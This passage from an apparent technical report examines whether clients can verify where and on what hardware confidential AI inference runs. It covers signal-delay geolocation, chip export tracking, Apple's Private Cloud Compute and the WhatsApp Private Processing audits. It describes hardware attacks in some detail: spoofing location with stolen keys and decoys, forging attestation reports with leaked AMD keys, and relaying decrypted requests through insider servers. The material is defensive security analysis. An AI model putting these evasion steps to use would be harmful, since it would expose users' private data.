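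A more thorough remedy is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the client verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. The service provider would prove that the quote and the TPM report agree, and that the TPM's certificate leads back to one of several approved clouds, without revealing which one. The same method could hide a processor's identifier among all those on a published list. Cloud operators would have to publish the root certificates or processor lists that the proof refers to, and Rezabek and colleagues expect persuading them to be the main difficulty.

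## Can signal delay show where a server is?

Signal delay can help check where a server is without relying on the operator's inventory, which does not change when someone carries a server out of the building. A computer in a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the server a request and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply cannot have come from far away.

### From time to distance

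Suppose the answer arrives after a time t. The signal has travelled out and back, and the server has spent some time p preparing its answer. If signals travel at speed v, the distance d to the server obeys

d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

The landmark usually cannot verify p, so the safe course is to treat it as zero:

d ≤ (v × t) / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 ms puts the server at most 200 km away. Each 10 ms of unexplained processing adds 1,000 km of uncertainty.

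Signal delay is hard to use with attestation because signing is slow. The 50 ms that a TDX quote took in the DCEA tests corresponds to a distance of 5,000 km, and the 300 ms for a vTPM report corresponds to 30,000 km, more than the distance between any two places on Earth. Subtracting the usual signing time doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker with a faster machine could put it farther away without increasing the total delay.

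A better protocol times only a short reply. The landmark and the server first agree on a fresh secret. The server then answers an unpredictable challenge with a quick calculation that uses the secret. After the timed reply, the server signs a record of the exchange.

The distance limit also depends on the signal speed v. Radio and laser links can carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so someone with such a link could keep a server farther away than a limit based on fibre allows. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers using the higher speed, which no signal can exceed. The same 2 ms then allows 300 km. But operators could no longer prove the location of many honestly declared machines, perhaps more than half by IAPS's rough estimate.

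### How accurate is it in practice?

One landmark gives a circle on the map. Several give overlapping circles, and the server must be somewhere in the overlap.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried to locate rented GPUs by signal delay. In two cases they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices with published positions. In *GeoFINDR*, Ider and Laurent (2025) used the same network to locate a computer on their campus near Paris, which stood in for a cloud server. They then repeated the test without the devices around Paris.

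| Test | Landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alpay and Alpay, NVIDIA B200 | 168, with a tightest limit of 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
| Alpay and Alpay, NVIDIA V100 | 167, with a tightest limit of 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site |
| Alpay and Alpay, a GPU said to be in Sofia | 30, with a tightest limit of 3,168 km | Right continent only |
| Ider and Laurent, with Paris landmarks | Many nearby | Error of about 22 km |
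| Ider and Laurent, without them | Nearest 135 km away | Error of 304 km when the claimed position was true, and 164 km on average when it was false |

How accurately signal delay can locate a server depends mostly on how close the landmarks are. In the Sofia test, the circles ruled out nine of the ten other cities that Alpay and Alpay tried, but Reykjavik fitted them as well as Sofia did. The earlier cloud studies that Ider and Laurent list had typical errors of roughly 90 to 170 km.

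The two GPU results measure agreement with the provider's claimed address, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a confirmed position. The 22 km figure comes from a single computer in a region with many landmarks, and it is only an estimate. GeoFINDR finds landmarks whose delays resemble the server's and calculates a weighted centre of their positions. This usually gives a better estimate than overlapping circles, but it doesn't rule out other locations.

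Long delays are hard to interpret because internet traffic takes detours. Ider and Laurent found that a 20 ms round trip could correspond to anything from 250 to 1,100 km. IAPS cites an average round trip of 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

A user's own device is therefore a poor landmark. If a phone's connection alone takes 30 ms, the phone can only place the server within 3,000 km. To locate the server more precisely, the client has to trust landmarks that someone else runs.

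### Farther is easy, nearer is hard

Whoever holds the server can make it look farther away by waiting before answering, but they cannot answer an unpredictable challenge before it arrives. A short delay is therefore good evidence that the server is near, while a long delay is no evidence that it is far away.

Methods that estimate a distance from each delay are easier to fool than methods that use delay only to set a strict upper limit on distance. IAPS describes a 2010 study in which added delays moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. With a strict upper limit, added delay only enlarges the circle in which the server could be, and a client that requires a small circle will refuse the server.

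A cheat can sometimes make a server look nearer, though not by beating light:

- *Private lines.* Leased fibre avoids the internet's detours and queues. It misleads any method that assumes ordinary internet speeds, but it cannot beat the limit for fibre itself. IAPS puts the cost of a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland at $7,800 to $117,000 a month.
- *Forged replies.* GeoFINDR runs inside the virtual machine and sends ordinary pings to the landmarks. Ping replies carry no signature, so a dishonest host could answer in a landmark's name. The landmarks need keys too.
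- *Bad landmarks.* An attacker who takes over a landmark can report any time they like. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the result by about 700 km. Honest landmarks can also be in the wrong place on the map. In the B200 test, one device reported an impossibly short delay for its registered position, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it.

The most serious weakness is that the landmark identifies the server by a secret key, so it measures the distance to whichever machine holds that key. If someone has extracted the key, a decoy can answer from the approved city while the real machine runs elsewhere. A dishonest service provider could rent a cheap computer near a Google data centre, put the key on it and pass the delay check.

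In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose recognising a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to update a counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. Across 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, the program identified the right one 98.8% of the time, and every time when it used the better of two runs.

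However, each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who made it 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide 2,900 km of distance. Tee and Happel acknowledge that a faster version or a good simulation of the chip would defeat the method. Alpay and Alpay also use a fingerprint, which they say closes the gap left by relays. But in the B200 test they timed replies from an open network port and took the fingerprint in a separate program, so the procedure doesn't ensure that the fingerprinted GPU is where the port is.

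### Tracking exported chips

Most current work on this method has a different purpose, which is to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. An export officer mainly wants to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country, which is much easier to determine than which building it is in.

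IAPS gives an example with a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo answers in 4.665 ms, which puts it within 933 km of the landmark and makes China implausible. A chip resold to Shanghai takes 24.24 ms, so it could be up to 4,848 km away. An officer cannot rule China out and investigates. IAPS treats these as one-way times, but ping times are normally round trips. If these are too, both distances should be halved, but the conclusion is the same.

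Estimates of the cost have risen. IAPS estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the landmarks alone at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It also notes that a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to a signal, so the method misses diversion during shipping.

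*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that locating chips by signal delay is feasible but has "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. Its researchers still prefer this method to the alternatives. One of them told Tavenner that they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. They would reserve inspections for following up suspicious results.

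Inspectors can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers after shipping the real ones to China. The Proof of Cloud alliance's inspectors face the same risk if they rely on labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would test whether they have the chips themselves.

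NVIDIA announced software in December 2025 that helps data centres monitor their GPUs. It estimates a chip's location from the signal delay between the chip and NVIDIA's servers, starting with the Blackwell generation, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Installation is optional, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* identifies this as a drawback, since a smuggler can choose not to install it. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still described the location feature as under development.

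The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism for detecting diverted chips, and delay checks are only one option. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that "periodic" audits would also qualify and objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they expect. Negotiators have since put the Act into the annual defence bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

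The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. NVIDIA has not confirmed this. The test results above support Foster on basic feasibility, but they don't show that the method would withstand a determined smuggler.

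Other critics fear that tracking could lead to features such as remote shutdown. Schneier (2025) reported in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in 2025 over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. The bill's supporters reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out any requirement for a kill switch. For confidential inference, the most important objection is that a chip's location means little without its context, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues. A chip in an approved country could still be controlled by someone who should not have it.

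### Labels stored in the server

An older approach relies on a location label instead of measuring where the server is. Around 2013, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with industry on a design in which an administrator stores the label in a server's TPM. When the server starts, it records the label in one of the TPM's registers along with the measurements of its software. A remote party can then check the TPM's signature and keep a workload off any server with the wrong label.

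In *Enforcing Data Geolocation Policies in Public Clouds using Trusted Computing* (2023), Abbas and Aslam describe a server that gets its location from a satellite receiver or a central database each time it starts, then adds that location to the TPM's registers. They seal the customer's decryption key to those registers. They prefer this approach to timing, which they call error-prone.

The TPM protects the label from later changes but cannot check whether it was true. If the database still lists a stolen server under Paris, the server will start up elsewhere with a Paris label and the key will work. A satellite receiver is no safer, since according to IAPS, researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes its signals. Hippeläinen and Oliver (2017) rightly state in *Towards Trusted Location Specific Information for Cloud Servers* that the evidence has to cover the source of the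 information as well as its delivery.

Labels still help prevent honest mistakes. Cloud software moves workloads between data centres automatically, and a label can stop it from sending medical records to the wrong country. Delay measurements can then check the label. If a server labelled Frankfurt answers a Frankfurt landmark within 1 ms, and nobody has copied the server's key, the server is within 100 km of that landmark.

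### From a region to a room

Signal delay can confirm a server's region, and often its country, if there are honest landmarks nearby and nobody has extracted the server's key. The country can be uncertain near a border. Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland are only about 100 km apart, so a circle around one may include the other.

Even the best limit in the GPU tests, 79 km, encloses an area of nearly 20,000 square kilometres, which could contain many data centres and workshops. Signal delay would reveal that a stolen server had been shipped to another continent, but could easily miss a move across town.

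Better clocks would help only a little. Moving a server 100 metres along a fibre changes the round trip by one millionth of a second, and the delay through ordinary network equipment varies by more than that. A landmark would have to be inside or right beside a building to single it out, and the client would then have to trust the operator not to tamper with the landmark. Someone can also fit an interposer to the server's memory without moving the server, which leaves the delay unchanged.

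## How do Apple and WhatsApp tie their services to particular machines?

Apple and Meta each decide in advance which machines may handle private requests, rather than having a user's phone measure how far away the servers are. Both have let outsiders examine part of that process. Apple has described stricter hardware inspections than Meta has, while Meta has published a more detailed account of the problems its auditors found.

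### How a server joins Apple's service

In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple designs the chips, builds the servers, writes the software and controls the data centres. It therefore both vouches for the chips and has custody of them, whereas Intel and AMD usually don't know who has custody of the processors they vouch for.

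The announcement, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, explains how a server joins the service.

1. During manufacturing, Apple lists the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
2. Apple then seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again, comparing data from independent sources. An observer with no ties to Apple monitors the process.
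4. Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret inside the server's Secure Enclave, a security processor that iPhones also have.
5. A user's device refuses to send data to any server whose certificate it cannot validate.

Apple certifies only servers that pass inspection, so a phone can check a server's certificate without needing a list of every server's identifier. A genuine Apple chip in somebody's workshop would fail the check. The images are particularly useful against interposers because they show inspectors what the server originally contained.

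But the certificate shows only that the server passed inspection on a certain day. After that, users depend on Apple's guards and the tamper switch. Apple doesn't explain in the announcement what the switch does when someone opens the case, or whether phones would then refuse the server.

### What could a tampered server read?

Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple includes active tampering in its threat model, and accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a server while it is processing a request. It therefore tries to prevent the attacker from choosing a victim, an approach it calls *target diffusion*.

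A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address from Apple, a technique called Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP). The request carries a single-use credential, which proves that the request is legitimate without identifying the sender. Apple's load balancer then offers the phone a small group of servers, and the phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Someone who has tampered with one server can't arrange for it to receive a particular politician's requests, because the load balancer doesn't know whose requests they are.

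A simple model gives an idea of how much this helps. Suppose the phone encrypts each request for k servers, picked at random from N, and the attacker controls one server. The chance that the attacker can decrypt at least one of r requests is

1 − (1 − k/N)^r

If k is 10 and N is 10,000 (both figures are invented), the chance is 0.1% for a single request and about 63% for someone who sends 1,000. So the attacker may eventually read something from a heavy user, but can't pick that user in advance. The attacker also has to work out who wrote the request from its contents, which may be easy if it is a letter to a lawyer.

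### What have outsiders checked?

Apple commissions audits of the system that admits servers to PCC. The audits examine how Apple provisions its servers, continues to verify them and protects the information inside them. Apple publishes the results every quarter as SOC 3 reports, a standard format from the American accountants' institute. Each report covers 12 months. *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the year to 30 April 2026, with Ernst & Young as auditor.

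This is better evidence about custody than anything in an attestation quote, because people from outside Apple examined procedures that no client can observe over a network. But the auditor's opinion is about whether Apple's controls worked over a year, and a phone can't use it to tell whether a particular server has been tampered with. The audits also exclude the performance and integrity of Apple's AI services. The April report cannot cover Google's machines, because Apple announced its move to Google's data centres only in June.

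Outsiders can check the software much more directly. Apple records the measurements of all PCC software in a public transparency log and promises to publish each production version within 90 days. Phones encrypt their requests only for servers whose attested software is in the log. Researchers can also run PCC software on a Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment.

A researcher called Drinor used that environment to find a serious flaw, CVE-2026-20685, in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. An attacker who could supply the server's configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect operational data to their own server, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Drinor received $150,000 for finding it. As in the NEAR AI break-in, the flaw was in the approved software, so neither attestation nor hardware inspection would have caught it.

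### Apple moves into Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, for tasks such as complex reasoning and tool use by AI agents. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Titan, a Google security chip covered in the next section. Apple's own servers continue to run alongside them, as InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* reports.

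Apple neither makes nor has custody of the processors in the PCC fleet's Google Cloud machines, so it has lost its earlier advantage there. It records all of this Google Cloud hardware in an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger.

Like any fleet list, the ledger could exclude keys from second-hand servers, but only if the phone, or software that the phone has already verified, checks it before the phone sends the user's data. Apple doesn't say in its announcement whether this check happens, who can read the ledger, or what an entry contains.

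InfoQ reports that Apple tracks every physical component independently of Google's attestation, which is a stronger claim than Apple's own. Apple may well do so, but Google's staff run the buildings, so Apple presumably depends on them for at least some of its information.

### Does the ledger show where a machine is?

Apple presents the ledger as a defence against supply-chain attacks and doesn't mention buildings or regions. InfoQ reports that the Google Cloud regions involved have not been disclosed. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asks what evidence users can get about where PCC processed a request, and whether companies with regulated users can keep requests within one region.

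Security researchers may be able to find out indirectly which region a PCC server is in. Google's public registry gives a region for its TDX machines, and Apple has promised researchers access to live PCC servers. A researcher who could read a server's processor identifier might be able to look it up in the registry, provided that Google lists PCC machines in the same way as its others. This still wouldn't show which region handles a particular user's request.

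### Two roots of trust

For any component that an attacker could misuse to steal user data, Apple bases its software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. It doesn't say which vendors vouch for which components. Suppose that Intel and Google both have to vouch for the software on a server. Someone who has extracted an Intel key with an interposer can forge Intel's evidence but still needs a false report from Titan. If the client insists on both, then

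cost of a false report = cost of forging Intel's evidence + cost of forging Google's evidence

If the client accepted either the Intel quote or the Titan report alone, the attacker would only have to pay for the cheaper forgery. The costs of the two forgeries add up only if both pieces of evidence must come from the same server. Otherwise, the attacker could combine a forged Intel quote with a genuine Titan report from another machine, as in the mix-and-match attack.

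The arrangement also protects less against Google than against anyone else. Google owns the building, so its staff can physically reach the Intel processors, and it also designs Titan. A conspiracy within the company might therefore undermine both roots, though it would probably need people from several teams. InfoQ concludes that compromising a single vendor isn't enough to break the chain of verification. That seems right for a dishonest employee at Intel or NVIDIA but less certain for Google.

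### Who controls the software on Google's machines?

Apple uses TDX to keep out the host's software, but it also treats everything from the firmware to the host's operating system as part of what it must be able to trust, and holds all of it to the same transparency rules as the rest of PCC. This should make an attack like TDXRay much harder to hide, because an administrator would have to get a modified hypervisor past checks on the host's software. These checks would not detect an interposer, which changes no software.

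Apple also keeps attested keys in a separate confidential VM, isolated from outside input. An attacker who breaks into the software that reads users' requests therefore doesn't immediately get the key needed for a relay attack.

Apple's devices accept only PCC software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google cannot substitute its own. Apple has promised to publish every program that runs on these servers.

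Outsiders can examine the software, and researchers in Apple's bounty programme are due to get access to live servers. But only Apple and Google know how a machine gets into the ledger, who inspects it beforehand and who can open it afterwards. In its announcement, Apple mentions no component imaging or outside observer for Google's machines. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write that the platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency, but they work at Google, which has custody of the machines.

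The system Apple announced in June was not yet complete. Apple said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview. It promised more technical detail at that month's Confidential Computing Summit and in an update to its PCC Security Guide later in the year.

### Two audits of WhatsApp's service

Meta's Private Processing summarises unread WhatsApp messages and suggests wording for new ones. Meta offers the service and houses the servers, but AMD makes the processors. In the design the auditors examined, a phone sends its request through a relay run by Fastly to a confidential VM called the Orchestrator. The phone checks the Orchestrator, which then checks the machines that run the AI models. Another company, Cloudflare, keeps a log of the software Meta approves.

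Before launch, Meta hired Trail of Bits and NCC Group to look for flaws. Trail of Bits reported its findings in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), and NCC Group reported its findings in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025).

| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days checking fixes | 115 person-days |
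| Findings | 28 | 21 |
| Fixed by the end | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Not fixed, or Meta accepted the risk | 8 | 5 |
| Hardware | No physical attacks attempted | Hardware supply chain not considered |

Trail of Bits rated eight of its findings as high severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational. Meta fully fixed six of the eight high-severity findings. The other two were that outsiders could not rebuild the confidential VMs' software from source code and confirm that it matched, and that attestation was not tied to Meta's own machines (finding 10).

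Hess and colleagues assumed a strong adversary, a Meta insider with lasting physical access to the servers. But they did not try to tamper with a server or measure what it leaks physically. They based their conclusions about physical attacks on earlier research and their study of the design.

### Finding 10: any genuine AMD chip would do

WhatsApp's client checked that AMD had certified the key that signed an attestation report, but not that the chip belonged to Meta. Hess and colleagues write that keys from compromised AMD processors were already freely available online, citing material that the Berlin team published with its voltage-glitching attack. AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips.

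In the auditors' scenario, a few Meta engineers take one of the published keys and set up a server inside Meta's network, between WhatsApp's users and the real service. They use the key to sign a false report with the expected measurements. Users' phones accept the report, and the engineers can read the messages. The engineers don't have to tamper with a processor or even own one, because someone else has already obtained the key.

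AMD's revocation system would not have stopped them. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that AMD can revoke the intermediate authority that certifies chips, but has no way to revoke a single chip's certificate.

They also point out that the phone encrypts its request to a gateway that Meta runs, so a successful connection shows that at least some of Meta's infrastructure was involved. An outsider with a stolen chip key would have to get past the gateway as well. The gateway doesn't protect against Meta's own engineers, who are among the people the service is supposed to keep out.

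The client can fix this by checking the chip's identifier. Hess and colleagues advise checking the one in the certificate, because AMD supplies it, whereas anyone who has the key that signs the report can put any CHIP_ID in the report.

Finding 8, which Meta fixed, was a similar mistake. The client read the firmware version from the report without comparing it with the certificate, so an attacker could present old, compromised firmware as up to date.

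### Finding 7: one theft, many victims

At the time of the audit, WhatsApp's reports contained no nonce, so the confidential VM could use the same key and report for any number of connections. Someone who extracted the key once could keep impersonating the VM without further access to the processor.

Hess and colleagues describe how engineers who could configure Meta's network, but had no access to the protected servers, might have done it.

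1. The engineers buy an ordinary AMD processor and start the genuine WhatsApp VM on it.
2. They attach a malicious memory device and use it to extract the VM's private key, which a genuine AMD report vouches for.
3. They take the key and the report into Meta's network and install a server between the gateway and the real service.
4. That server decrypts each request, records it and passes it on, so the user still gets a normal answer.

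Attacks on memory are often unreliable, and some attacks that observe a running program need millions of signatures. In a working data centre, repeated failures might attract attention. But without a nonce, the attack only has to succeed once, on any AMD processor the engineers can buy.

Meta now includes a nonce from the client in every report. Trail of Bits still recommends attesting to a value derived from the whole handshake. A nonce alone does not stop the relay attack described earlier, or an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key.

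### Meta's fix and what the auditors wanted

In response to finding 10, Meta began to record each server's hardware identifiers when it first enrols the machine, so that it can spot unexpected changes later. It also began to publish a hash of each approved processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log.

Hess and colleagues rated this a partial fix. If someone tampers with a server before Meta enrols it, Meta will record it as normal. Outsiders can use the log to see which chips Meta approved, but not whether those chips are sound. Meta replied that the log was sufficient protection and that a future design would add cryptographically verifiable host attestation.

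Meta's argument is fairly strong for keys that are already public. Anyone can compare the log with the known compromised chips, so Meta would leave evidence if it approved one. The argument is weaker for a key secretly extracted from one of Meta's approved processors, because the log entry would look ordinary.

The auditors wanted the log to be part of a wider system of physical controls.

| Advice | Reason |
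|---|---|
| Use only AMD's Zen 4 chips or newer | Researchers had published cheap key-extraction attacks on Zen 2 and Zen 3 |
| Inspect new hardware, watch its installation, lock it up and apply numbered seals | Tampering should leave visible signs |
| Give each approved server a Meta certificate that contains its chip's identifier | Phones could then refuse other chips |
| Keep that certificate's private key only in working memory, and cut the power if someone opens the case | An opened server would lose its authorisation |
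| Limit connection certificates to about one hour and server certificates to about 24 hours | A stolen key would soon stop working |
| Use AMD's chip-specific keys, not the company-wide VLEK | One compromised chip could expose the shared key |

Only the security staff would know the serial numbers on the seals, which should stop a technician from breaking a seal and replacing it with a copy. If the key that phones require is kept only in working memory, as advised, someone who opens a server to fit an interposer erases the key, and Meta then has to investigate before it enrols the server again. This works as long as the investigators are not involved in the attack.

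Following the advice against the VLEK means losing a certificate that identifies the company, since a chip-specific key doesn't identify the chip's owner. But an insider could extract the shared VLEK from a single tampered chip that never appears in any public log. With a chip-specific key, a client or auditor can at least check that particular chip against a list.

Bakos Lang and colleagues considered glitching, a physical attack, a lesser concern because it requires access, special tools, expertise and perhaps luck. Elsewhere in their report, though, they call it a viable method that is unlikely to disappear. The published keys are a good reason to take it seriously, because once a key is on the internet, the difficulty of the attack no longer protects anyone.

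### What had changed by October 2026?

Meta updated *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), its technical description of the service, on 20 October 2026. The system differs in several respects from the one the auditors examined.

The confidential VM now creates a new key pair for each connection, whereas in 2025 Bakos Lang and colleagues described a pair that the VM created at startup and might use for a long time. One stolen key is therefore much less useful to a thief, and a relay attacker must steal a new key during each handshake.

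Meta now lists "authorized host identities" among the items in Cloudflare's log that outside researchers can audit. Every three hours, Meta publishes a revocation list that covers all the logged items, and each signature on the list expires after 24 hours. If clients require a valid entry for the chip, Meta can shut out a compromised server within about a day.

It is less clear whether phones require a transparency proof for the chip. Meta says the client requires "all expected transparency proofs", but doesn't say outright that one of these has to cover the chip. Phones have AMD's root key and the log provider's key built in, but not the Meta root certificate for approved servers that the auditors recommended.

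The log also depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Meta describes it as a simple log that a third party maintains, without the cryptographic structure that would let outsiders prove nobody had altered it. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta rather than with WhatsApp's users. The users' main protection is that both companies would damage their reputations if they were caught helping Meta to cheat.

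Another change may make tampering with a server more useful to an attacker. In the audited design, requests went through Fastly's relay, which hid users' internet addresses from Meta. The relay still hides the address while Meta's system selects a server, but for some features the phone may then connect through Meta's own network. Meta relies on random selection and limits on retries to prevent anyone from steering a chosen user to a particular server. However, an insider who had tampered with a server and could see the network traffic might be able to tell whose messages had reached it.

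### What does Meta say about physical access?

Meta acknowledges that someone might tamper with its servers or present a compromised server as legitimate. It lists encrypted memory, standard data-centre security and anonymous routing among its defences, but not the seals, power switches or independent inspections that its auditors proposed. Its claim that encryption prevents anyone from inspecting the memory is too strong, given the TEE.fail attack.

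The GPUs are more exposed in some ways. Meta acknowledges that the memory of its NVIDIA H100 chips is unencrypted, as are the NVLink connections that carry data between GPUs when a model runs on several. It relies on the chip's tight packaging and high speed to protect the memory, and partly on the lack of commercial tapping equipment to protect NVLink. Such equipment may yet become available, since equipment for tapping the main memory bus has become far cheaper. Meta says it is evaluating newer hardware, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, that can encrypt the NVLink connections.

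### What can a WhatsApp user check?

Users who switch on reports in WhatsApp can export a record of their requests, including attestation information for every TEE that processed their data. An expert could take the AMD certificates from this record, look for them in Cloudflare's log and compare them with the certificates of chips known to be compromised. Few users will do this, but if Meta were using chips it had never listed, a handful of volunteers could show that it was.

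The main fields that Meta describes in the exported record include the user's time zone and telephone country code, but not the server's location. Meta has at least a rough location for the server, since it considers region when selecting one.

Google's Private AI Compute also combines processing on the user's device with a protected cloud. eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* cites an NCC Group audit that supports the service's privacy claims and reports that Google is willing to publish software hashes. But Google controls the infrastructure, so a published hash doesn't show who can open the servers.

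The table compares what a client can verify in the Apple and Meta services.

| Service | Machine | Owner | Location | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's servers | The phone checks a certificate that Apple issues after inspection | Apple, through the same certificate | Not shown | No direct check; users rely on Apple's seals, tamper switches and audits |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Apple keeps a ledger, but its announcement doesn't say whether phones check it | Google, according to Apple | Not shown; regions undisclosed | No direct check; users rely on Google's guards and on Apple's supervision |
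| WhatsApp Private Processing | The phone checks for a genuine AMD chip; researchers can compare its certificate with a public log | Meta, indirectly, through its gateway and the log | Not shown | No direct check; users rely on Meta's data-centre security |

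## Can the hardware supply chain be trusted?

Guards at a data centre protect a server only after it arrives. By then many companies have handled its parts, and others will handle them during repairs and after the cloud operator sells the machine. According to *AI Infrastructure*, a product page from Eclypsium, which sells hardware checks, each server contains dozens of components and thousands of compiled programs.

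### From design to disposal

The table follows a typical server with an Intel or AMD processor and NVIDIA GPUs.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could do | Would attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The chip maker's engineers; suppliers of ready-made circuits and design software | Hide functions in the circuits or weaken the keys | No; the chip still signs with genuine keys |
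| Chip manufacture | Staff at the factory and the packaging and testing plants | Alter the circuits or copy secrets as the chip receives them | No |
| Assembly | The server maker, its subcontractors and its firmware suppliers | Add a component or alter firmware | Added components, no; firmware, only if something measures it and the client knows the right value |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouses, customs officers and anyone who can divert a parcel | The same as at assembly | The same as at assembly |
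| Installation | The cloud's technicians and contractors | Fit an interposer or enrol the wrong machine | No |
| Repair | Technicians and suppliers of spare parts | Replace memory, network cards or the motherboard | A new processor has a new identifier; most other parts leave no trace in a quote |
| Disposal | Resellers, recyclers and buyers | Extract keys from a working chip | No, until someone revokes the keys or removes the chip from a fleet list |

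Tampering at the first two stages is the hardest to carry out and to find. To compare a finished chip with its design, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it. A buyer can test samples this way, but not the chip that will run the service.

Assembly and shipping give an attacker easier targets, especially the firmware on the motherboard. A confidential VM's quote mostly leaves that firmware out, because TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to protect the VM even if the motherboard's firmware is malicious. (BadRAM showed that this can fail.)

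One attractive target is the *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to restart a server or replace its firmware remotely. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. runZero's scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. Its *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) describes ways to bypass the login and gain extra privileges in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware.

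A hacked BMC could also provide the firmware access that the software attack on AMD's Milan keys requires, without anyone entering the building.

### The chip maker's special position

In theory, users of a TEE have to trust only the processor's manufacturer, according to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*. But the manufacturer both issues the certificates that a client accepts and signs the firmware that enforces the protection. If someone stole the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, or an employee misused it, the processor would accept malicious firmware as genuine. As in the voltage-glitching attack, the client's check would still succeed, because the confidential VM's measurement doesn't cover that firmware.

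A compromised chip maker still needs to get malicious firmware onto a particular server. The cloud operator usually controls firmware installation, so an attack on a chosen user would probably require cooperation between the two companies or a break-in at one of them.

No public evidence shows that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA has built a backdoor into its chips. The best-known recent accusation came from China and concerned NVIDIA's H20. A reader on Schneier's blog quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, as being "skeptical" of it.

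Researchers have extracted secrets that should never leave a chip. In March 2026, Mark Ermolov obtained the SGX Global Wrapping Key, one of Intel's root keys, from a Gemini Lake processor. Unmitigated Risk, a blog on security hardware, says the leak can't be patched because the key is in the chip's fuses. Gemini Lake is a line of cheap PC processors, so the result does not by itself compromise the servers that run AI models.

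### How Google forged AMD's updates

An AMD processor is supposed to load a microcode patch, which changes its built-in instructions, only if AMD has signed it. In 2024 five Google researchers found a way around this check. They called the flaw EntrySign, and its public catalogue number is CVE-2024-56161.

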